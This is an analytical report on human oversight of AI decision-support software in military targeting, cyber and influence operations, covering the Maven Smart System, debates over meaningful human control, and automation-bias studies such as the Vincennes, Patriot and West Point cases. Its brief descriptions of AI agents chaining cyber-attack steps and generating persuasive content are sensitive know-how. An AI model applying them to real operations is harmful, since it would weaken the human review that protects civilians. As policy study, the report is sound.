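# Human oversight of AI in military decision support, cyber operations and influence operations

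## How AI enters military planning, intelligence, cyber and information work

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, draw up plans, run parts of cyber operations and write material meant to persuade. In most of the uses described here, software gives a person a map, list, summary or recommendation, and the person decides what to do with it. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, that decision support may matter more than autonomy in weapons and that this debate has overshadowed it.

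In March 2026, during the US war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with his words. Both statements can be true, but by the time an officer approves a strike, software may have picked the object out of hours of video, labelled it, left other objects off the screen and ranked the weapons that could hit it. The officer still formally makes the decision, but how much of it remains open depends on what the officer can check, how much time there is to check it and whether refusing is a practical option.

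### What counts as decision support

An AI decision support system is software that gathers data and gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations, while the person formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computerised decision support to the 1970s, when programmers built intricate decision trees by hand. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large sets of examples. This lets them handle video or free text, but often nobody can explain why they produced a particular output.

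The outputs differ in how far they go. A map of known enemy positions describes. An estimate of where a convoy will be tonight predicts, and a ranked list of the batteries that could fire on it prescribes. One system can do all of this at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the whole class by six functions, which they expect a full system to combine:

| Function | What the software does | Military example |
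|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and links many kinds of data in near real time | Satellite images, sensor reports, weather, troop positions, social media |
| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's job | For a senior artillery officer: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to attack them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A duty officer's screen, arranged for one task |
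| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Sending fire orders to artillery units after a person approves |
| Share | Passes the common picture to other authorised users | Removing classified details before an ally receives a report |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Reading unit status from the army's artillery control system and returning target assignments |

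Of ingesting, generating and automating, only generating closely resembles advice. Ingesting determines what the advice can be about, and automating begins once the person has decided, so the software acts both before and after the decision. For a related reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with a warning that it presumes the system strengthens the human role, which is still in question.

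Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that such a weapon need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. In practice, the two kinds of system differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a farm vehicle as a tank attacks it, whereas the same error in a decision support system causes no harm until a person accepts the label and acts on it. With decision support, preventing harm therefore depends on whether people can challenge or discard a wrong output.

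The same system can support a human decision or act without one. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which it engages by itself. Newer decision-support software is also moving closer to automatic engagement. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* draws on conversations in May 2026 with Palantir, the American data company behind the US military's main decision-support platform. It reports that parts of Palantir's software can run automatically until an operator approves a target, and that the system then completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on through a phone or tablet. Such a system counts as decision support only because an operator gives that one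 approval.

### One target, from aim to assessment

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from setting aims, through finding and checking a target, to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases (aims, target identification, execution, assessment) and stress that in practice the phases overlap and loop back. Decision support can be used in any phase, whereas an autonomous weapon acts only in execution.

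Suppose a port that a force needs is under missile fire. The force's commander makes stopping that fire an aim for the week, and planners and lawyers limit what units may strike. People do this work, and in 2025 Blanchard and Bruun judged AI support for setting such aims to be more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames run with AI may indirectly influence which aims are set.

A drone films a farm road. A computer-vision model trained on many labelled pictures of vehicles picks out one shape in the video and labels it a missile launcher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces use, shows such a detection inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. An analyst then confirms or rejects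 the label.

Next, data fusion software puts the detection on one map with radar returns, intercepted signals, satellite images and earlier reports, which analysts once had to consult on separate terminals. The Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen a good deal. For the invented launcher, fusion might tie the yellow box to a radio signal that analysts had already linked to a missile unit. This strengthens the identification if the signal came from the vehicle, but if it came from a passing car, the map shows two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

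The analyst asks for background on what has happened at this farm over the past month. A language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data, uses the stored reports and detections to write a paragraph, perhaps with suggested courses of action. A former technology chief of the Maven programme has described both uses. There is little public detail on how much units rely on them, and a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023 showed an imagined workflow with features still to come.

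A user can turn the launcher into a formal target with a few mouse clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer demonstrating the platform: "left click, right click, left click". Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander approves the package, refuses it or asks for more. After an approval, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the chosen unit, whose crew fires. A drone films the site again, and an analyst compares the pictures with the help of software and judges whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone else. That judgement is then used to draw up the next list of targets.

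People act at several points in this chain, each working from the previous step's output. The commander may never have watched the video. The label "launcher" began as a statistical match, then went through a confirmation, a map, a summary and a ranking, and may not have been tested again at any of these steps.

Such software could also improve human review by giving people more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before it was available, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. But the hours saved could instead go into a longer list of targets, which could make review worse, and nothing in the software determines how they are used. CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing,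 not rigour.

### Plans, networks and audiences

Campaign planners decide what a force will do over days or months and with what means. AI could help with the air tasking cycle, the process US commanders use to turn guidance into a day's flights. Planners nominate targets, match each to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers, then issue one order covering 24 hours of missions. This takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War, and much of the data is kept in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software, which does not yet exist, that would keep the data in one place, allocate aircraft much as parcel companies route deliveries, and draft the orders. People would still make the judgements in mission planning. At the strategic level, AI might simulate an adversary's response to a plan, but Nadibaidze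 and colleagues found few public details about this in 2024.

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or defend systems. An attacker looks for exposed machines, finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, moves through the network and chooses what to steal or damage. A defender watches traffic for signs of this activity and isolates affected machines. Language models that can write and run code can do many of these steps, and an AI agent, a model set up to take a series of actions towards a goal, can chain them together. A person may then approve a whole operation without seeing each step. Cyber operations also provide information for targeting on the ground. Ukraine's Griselda system processes information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked enemy databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in 2023 that information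 reaches its recipient 28 seconds after entering the system.

An influence operation is an organised effort, often concealed, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. AI can draft posts and articles, translate them, invent their supposed authors and vary the wording for different readers. Developers working for Ukraine have also used AI to search social media for complaints from Russian soldiers, to find units low on supplies or morale. An influence operation has no single moment equivalent to firing a weapon. An officer can approve a theme, an audience or a batch of messages, and how much of the content the officer leaves unread depends on which of these they approve.

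### The growth of the Maven Smart System

Project Maven shows how quickly such software can spread. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set it up in April 2017, mainly to process drone video that analysts could not keep up with. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a formation that deploys at short notice, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. The corps kept revising the system in 90-day rounds, with soldiers and programmers working side by side, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting.

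The best-known claim about the platform comes from these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. It compares staffing in an exercise with staffing in a war and gives no error rate for either cell, so it does not show whether the smaller team misidentifies more targets or fewer. Later repetitions of the claim, including those by CSIS and by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), add no independent measurement. NGA states on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's models meet or exceed human performance in detection, classification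 and tracking, but it gives no test results.

The reported number of Maven users has grown since 2024. A contract in May of that year provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, Whitworth gave a figure of 20,000 active users (2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). That figure covered people who reached NGA's part of Maven through more than 35 tools, so it may not match the number of accounts on the Maven Smart System. Pentagon officials put the platform's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They also credited the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war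 against Iran, an average of about 340 a day.

By then the platform was being used for more than its original purpose. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). From 1 October the Marine Corps made accounts available to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also reported a contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. As more people use the platform, more of them act on the same detections, including any that are wrong.

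Other countries are buying or building comparable tools. Poland has signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 30 November 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry developed the Delta platform with NATO partners to give commanders live maps and other information for deciding where to attack. Israel has used systems named Gospel and Lavender to propose targets in Gaza. China is experimenting with tools to support battlefield and strategic decisions.

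## What human oversight requires

Debates about military AI usually describe the human role by its place in a loop, the repeated process of finding, selecting and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A human on the loop watches the system work and can stop it. The human is out of the loop when nobody supervises an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is.

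Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, with a person in the loop, if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to an operator and times the shot, as long as the operator keeps the decision to select targets. This holds whether the operator studies a column of tanks for an hour before selecting it or accepts every suggestion within two seconds. The definition of on-the-loop systems comes closer to a test of the quality of oversight, since operators must be able to end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". But operators who are able to stop the weapon may have no way of knowing that they should.

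A person can give up control of a system and still exercise judgment over what it does. In a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States gave the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants. The same paper describes an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises little judgment, if any, because the operator is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve what the weapon recommends.

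Having a person in the loop guarantees only nominal oversight, in which someone must approve a decision but may not be able to judge it. To catch errors, the reviewer needs enough information and time, an independent way to check, the authority to refuse, and later feedback.

### Control, judgment, or both

Governments and campaigners have tried to capture this difference in a phrase. Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013), an early statement of the idea, criticised British policy. Ministers had promised that people would always control weapons, but a military doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if its control system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some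 of a weapon's parameters, so a bare promise of human control rules out very little. It asked for accountability, for a positive human action to start each attack, and for information, including why any object had been suggested as a target. That last demand fits decision support closely, although the paper was about autonomous weapons.

Article 36 (2016) later derived the phrase from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the attack in any substantive sense. The organisation admitted that "meaningful" is vague. It meant the word to mark a threshold that negotiators still had to define, and it accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" would need defining too. The phrase specifies "individual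 attacks" because the law of armed conflict requires people to judge each attack. If a commander could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, nobody would have to judge each strike. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase was entering use without those words, so it could equally mean control over weapon systems or over their critical functions.

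The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase survived that year's revision of the directive unchanged, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again not explained it. In its working paper, the United States defends the loose wording by arguing that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon, and that less human involvement may be better when a ship's gun has to hit an incoming missile. It also objects to "control" as a goal, arguing that control systems vary too much between weapons for a common standard to be useful, and that control is only a means of carrying out the commander's intentions lawfully.

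"Judgment" is the better word for what the button-pressing operator lacks, but "appropriate" sets no minimum. The American paper implies a minimum when it discounts reflexive approval, but the directive's phrase does not state one. An official who thinks ten seconds is appropriate for a given target can use the phrase as easily as one who insists on an hour.

In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for "meaningful human control and judgement" in decisions that put the life and dignity of people in armed conflict at risk. Because this wording applies to decisions rather than to weapons, it also covers software that only gives advice. The ICRC's wording on autonomous weapons is narrower. The title of its November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons*,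 includes the phrase "meaningful human control over the use of force". Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026), describes a newer formula, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the flexibility of the American wording with both "judgment" and "control". A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), so states still have no binding text that settles the wording.

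### Five conditions, removed one at a time

Effective oversight has five conditions. The first four come from the ICRC's practical advice, which says users should be able to understand and challenge the software's output, have time to deliberate, compare the output with another source, and be free in practice to disregard it. Marijan adds the fifth, which is rigorous review after strikes and ways of learning from failure.

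Suppose the vehicle on the farm road, labelled "missile launcher", is really a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The officer who must approve the strike can open the video behind the label and see that the model reacted to long tubes on a flat bed. The officer has twenty minutes to decide, and an analyst who has not seen the label can check images from a different sensor. The officer can also refuse without penalty, and knows from earlier strikes how often such labels are wrong. Under these conditions, the officer will probably catch the error. In each variation below, one condition is missing and the officer approves the strike. The log records the same name, time and decision each time, so an inspector who read only the log could not tell the variations apart.

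An officer without information sees only a point on a map and the words "missile launcher, high priority". The officer can still ask for a second opinion but does not know what to ask. Another sensor confirms that there is a large vehicle on the road, but not that it is a missile launcher.

Oversight requires time. An officer who has the video and an analyst available but only twenty seconds to decide will not open the video. Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut some targeting tasks from hours to minutes and others from minutes to seconds. The ICRC contrasts this with "tactical patience", the practice of deliberately slowing down, which US Army guidance treats as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

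An officer who has no independent way to check the label may study the video for the full twenty minutes and still see a launcher, because the label has suggested what the tubes are. The written summary and the map agree, but both are based on the same detection.

An officer can lose the authority to reject a target even when the screen still has a "reject" button. Suppose the officer recognises the lorry, but approval takes one click while refusal requires a written explanation to a superior who wants the port safe by the end of the week. Or suppose a rejected target goes to the next officer on shift, so that the first officer's knowledge does not protect the driver.

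An officer could catch this particular lorry without feedback, but over months the lack of it weakens oversight. Someone who never learns what the strikes hit cannot tell whether such labels are wrong once in fifty times or once in three, or which ones deserve the full twenty minutes. The feedback also has to come from outside the system. If an analyst assesses the strike by comparing images that still carry the original label, the burnt lorry is recorded as a destroyed launcher, and the officer has a reason to trust the next label more. Correct refusals leave even less evidence, because few people go back to examine a farm that nobody attacked.

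A real launcher may fire or drive away while the analyst is checking it, and an incoming missile may leave no time for review. A force can reasonably decide that some targets do not allow full review. It has then accepted nominal oversight for those targets, and it would be more honest to plan for the resulting errors than to count the officer's approval as protection against them.

### The argument that a human decision is safeguard enough

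Many officials hold that decision support needs no special rules. Set out in steps, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. With decision support, a person decides whether to use force.
2. A person who decides is responsible for the decision and can prevent errors.
3. The safeguards that armed forces already apply to human decisions, such as training, orders and the law of armed conflict, are therefore enough.

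Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026), call it a "flawed presumption" that decision support software preserves human judgment because it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. Vice Admiral Whitworth drew a similar distinction when he called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) quotes him and explains that UN talks on autonomous weapons leave decision support off their formal agenda because, in theory, people make the decisions. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) finds a similar assumption in the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, because drawing the line there suggests that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard.

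The weak point is the claim that a person who decides is responsible and can prevent errors, because responsibility and the ability to prevent errors are separate things. The claim about responsibility is sound. The American working paper says that people answer for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they use, because machines "are not intervening moral agents", and the ICRC agrees that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a program. But responsibility only establishes who must answer for a strike. Whether that person could have prevented the error is a factual question that depends on the five conditions. The officer with twenty seconds and the officer with twenty minutes bear the same formal responsibility for the lorry, but only the officer with twenty minutes had a fair chance of recognising it.

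In its paper, the United States cites studies of Patriot air defence batteries that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes that such failures often come from operator error, which better training could prevent. Training helps with some errors, but it cannot give an operator a second source of evidence or more time.

The officer's choice is also narrower than it looks because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways write, decision support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The officer can reject the lorry but cannot select the real launcher that the model missed. Villar goes further and argues that once a system produces target profiles ready for attack, the operator lacks the context for a legal judgment and contributes only "nominal input". She exempts tools that only present information. This distinction seems too sharp, because an officer who can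 open the video behind a profile recovers some of the context, and a map that recommends nothing still leaves things out. Experiments on reliance, rather than definitions, are needed to establish how often people use the means of checking they have.

Defenders of the existing safeguards can reasonably reply that staffs filtered what commanders saw long before software did. A general reads a summary that a colonel wrote from other people's summaries, and no general has watched all the film or questioned all the prisoners. If effective oversight requires the five conditions in full, hardly any commander has exercised it. Fatal errors also happen without AI. In 2026 a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, and Marijan notes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence, rather than AI, as the likely cause.

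The reply is right about commanders, so oversight can't require the person who signs to check everything personally. But commanders could leave so much unchecked because other people had handled each step and could object. The ICRC, drawing on Holland Michel, warns that one complex system can merge many steps, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user then decides only whether to rely on the system. Without error rates, nobody can tell whether the 20-person targeting cell in the American exercise did without only people who moved data around, or also without people who noticed mistakes while moving it.

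A commander can also ask a staff officer how sure he is, and learns over time which officers exaggerate. This is harder with machine-learning software, according to the ICRC, because its assumptions are difficult to show to users and it can fail in ways that testers did not foresee. The software also repeats its errors. One model may misidentify the same kind of lorry on every screen that shows its detections, whereas two tired analysts will probably misread different pictures. An enemy who discovers a weakness like this in the model can exploit it, often without the operators noticing.

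Unlike a staff officer, a model can be tested on thousands of labelled pictures before anyone relies on it, and engineers can record everything it produces. The ICRC accepts that well-designed systems may help commanders take account of more of the available information. Software may well be the better filter. But staff also did a good deal of checking in the course of their work, and a force that replaces them has to deliberately build that checking into the new process.

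The five conditions then apply to the whole chain as well as to the officer at its end. Somebody has to be able to catch the errors typical of each step, and the commander has to know who that is. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose something similar for the Pentagon. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and people would carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. These reviews would use up some of the time the software saves, and speed is a main reason armed forces want the software.

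## Trusting the machine too much and too little

A reviewer who has enough information and time can still give a machine's advice the wrong weight. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice that is better than one's own judgement.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on the lorry because the software has labelled it a missile launcher. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a real launcher because no yellow box surrounds it. Algorithm aversion might instead lead the officer to reject a correct label on a hunch, leaving the launcher free to fire again.

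Whether someone trusts a system too much or too little depends on how good its advice usually is, so one bad outcome proves neither. An officer who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally approve a wrongful strike without having trusted it too much. A single decision does not show how much the person trusted the system, so experimenters often use a cruder measure, counting each acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias and each rejection of right advice as aversion.

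### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, correctly showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder signal. But the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending towards them, and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

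*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The official record supports only part of that. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the Aegis data were accurate. But he added that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement.

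The crew seem to have misread the machine more than they distrusted it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, describes two mix-ups. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Later the captain asked what track 4474 was doing and was told it was descending. This was true, but by then the computer had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending to a carrier. The investigators in 1988 could not explain the altitude error. The Vincennes crew therefore acted against correct machine data, but the case is a weak example of aversion because they thought the data agreed with them.

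Another officer tracking the same aircraft that morning, Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides, trusted the machine too much. He saw the aircraft climbing, detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an F-14, and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes, whose output he had not seen, gave a better picture than his own.

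Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he gave the order to fire. Even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked the ship.

The Patriot losses of 2003 are a clearer example of too much trust. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes, including weak communication between air defence systems and poor performance by the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. It also found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to "trust the system's software".

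The second loss happened after commanders had tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, so after that loss units kept their launchers on standby to let somebody take a second look before firing. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries below were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at the false track, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

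An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. His account weakens the American argument that better training can prevent such errors, because in this case training had encouraged the excessive trust. He also writes that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated, whatever its formal mode.

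The crews also faced an unusual mix of traffic, with nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, according to the Defense Science Board. The batteries fired on eleven targets, and two of these, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is only about one error per 20,000 flights. An operator deciding whether to stop an engagement needs to know the error rate per target fired on, and a crew that has heard only the rate per flight will trust the system too much.

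After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission. No more missiles came, so this new distrust of the system did no harm. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the planned scenario.

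### Aircraft identification at West Point

Accident reports cannot show how common either failure is, because investigators do not examine the thousands of decisions that end without an accident. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure reliance directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw an aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

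Participants answered first, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which it said had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

People with a middling background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to feel competent but not enough to see a tool's limits. However, switching is the right choice when the advice is right, so the curve measures reliance rather than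 bias. The study also had few experts, with only 25 of 9,016 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in responses to AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

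| Result | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice, as the study counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all counted trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The modelled rates, 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), cover only trials with wrong advice, so they are a better guide to how often people make the error when the AI is wrong. The two confidence intervals do not overlap.

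The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials they report for cadets are close to the total for every easy round with AI advice. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The civilian total fits the same calculation. The count therefore probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Because the study defines following advice as switching to it, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. If the count does include such trials, the 44 percent figure greatly overstates aversion, and the similarity between cadets and civilians is weak evidence about distrust.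 Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without particularly distrusting the machine.

The result on wrong advice is more robust, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model, neither AI background nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for both. Selection into West Point or some other part of military training might explain the gap. Timing might also explain it, since the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar.

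Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. The civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. A sensible reviewer should also give more weight to a better-tested adviser, although in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

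The cadets were students, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the AI had missed. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. An analyst using the Maven Smart System usually sees the yellow box first and may never form a separate opinion, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to such work.

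*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher test that produced far more reliance. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. In the first experiment, the robot told the 135 participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They still reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of the cases in which it disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed.

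The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly. The West Point figure also covers all trials with wrong advice, whereas Holbrook's covers only disagreements. One difference that probably matters a good deal is that West Point's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide in the easy rounds, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory to rely on and got no feedback. Participants who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had also been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. Without an independent way to check, people who doubt themselves may treat the machine's opinion as evidence even when it isn't.

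People may defer to human advisers as readily as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When advised to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. Of these 30, 28 changed again after the same adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors, and without a group that received no advice, the study can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. But it gives no sign that a commander would be harder to sway with a human adviser than with software.

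### Officers' trust, explanations and practice

Serving officers express selective rather than blind trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a war against a strong adversary and rated their trust in the technology. Features such as its precision, purpose and regulation were varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed its use.

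The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. This is understandable but not entirely reassuring, since an intelligence error can lead to a strike. Lushenko also measured the trust officers reported, not how they acted on recommendations. An officer who distrusts imprecise systems may still approve the lorry as a target because nothing on the screen shows that the label is weak.

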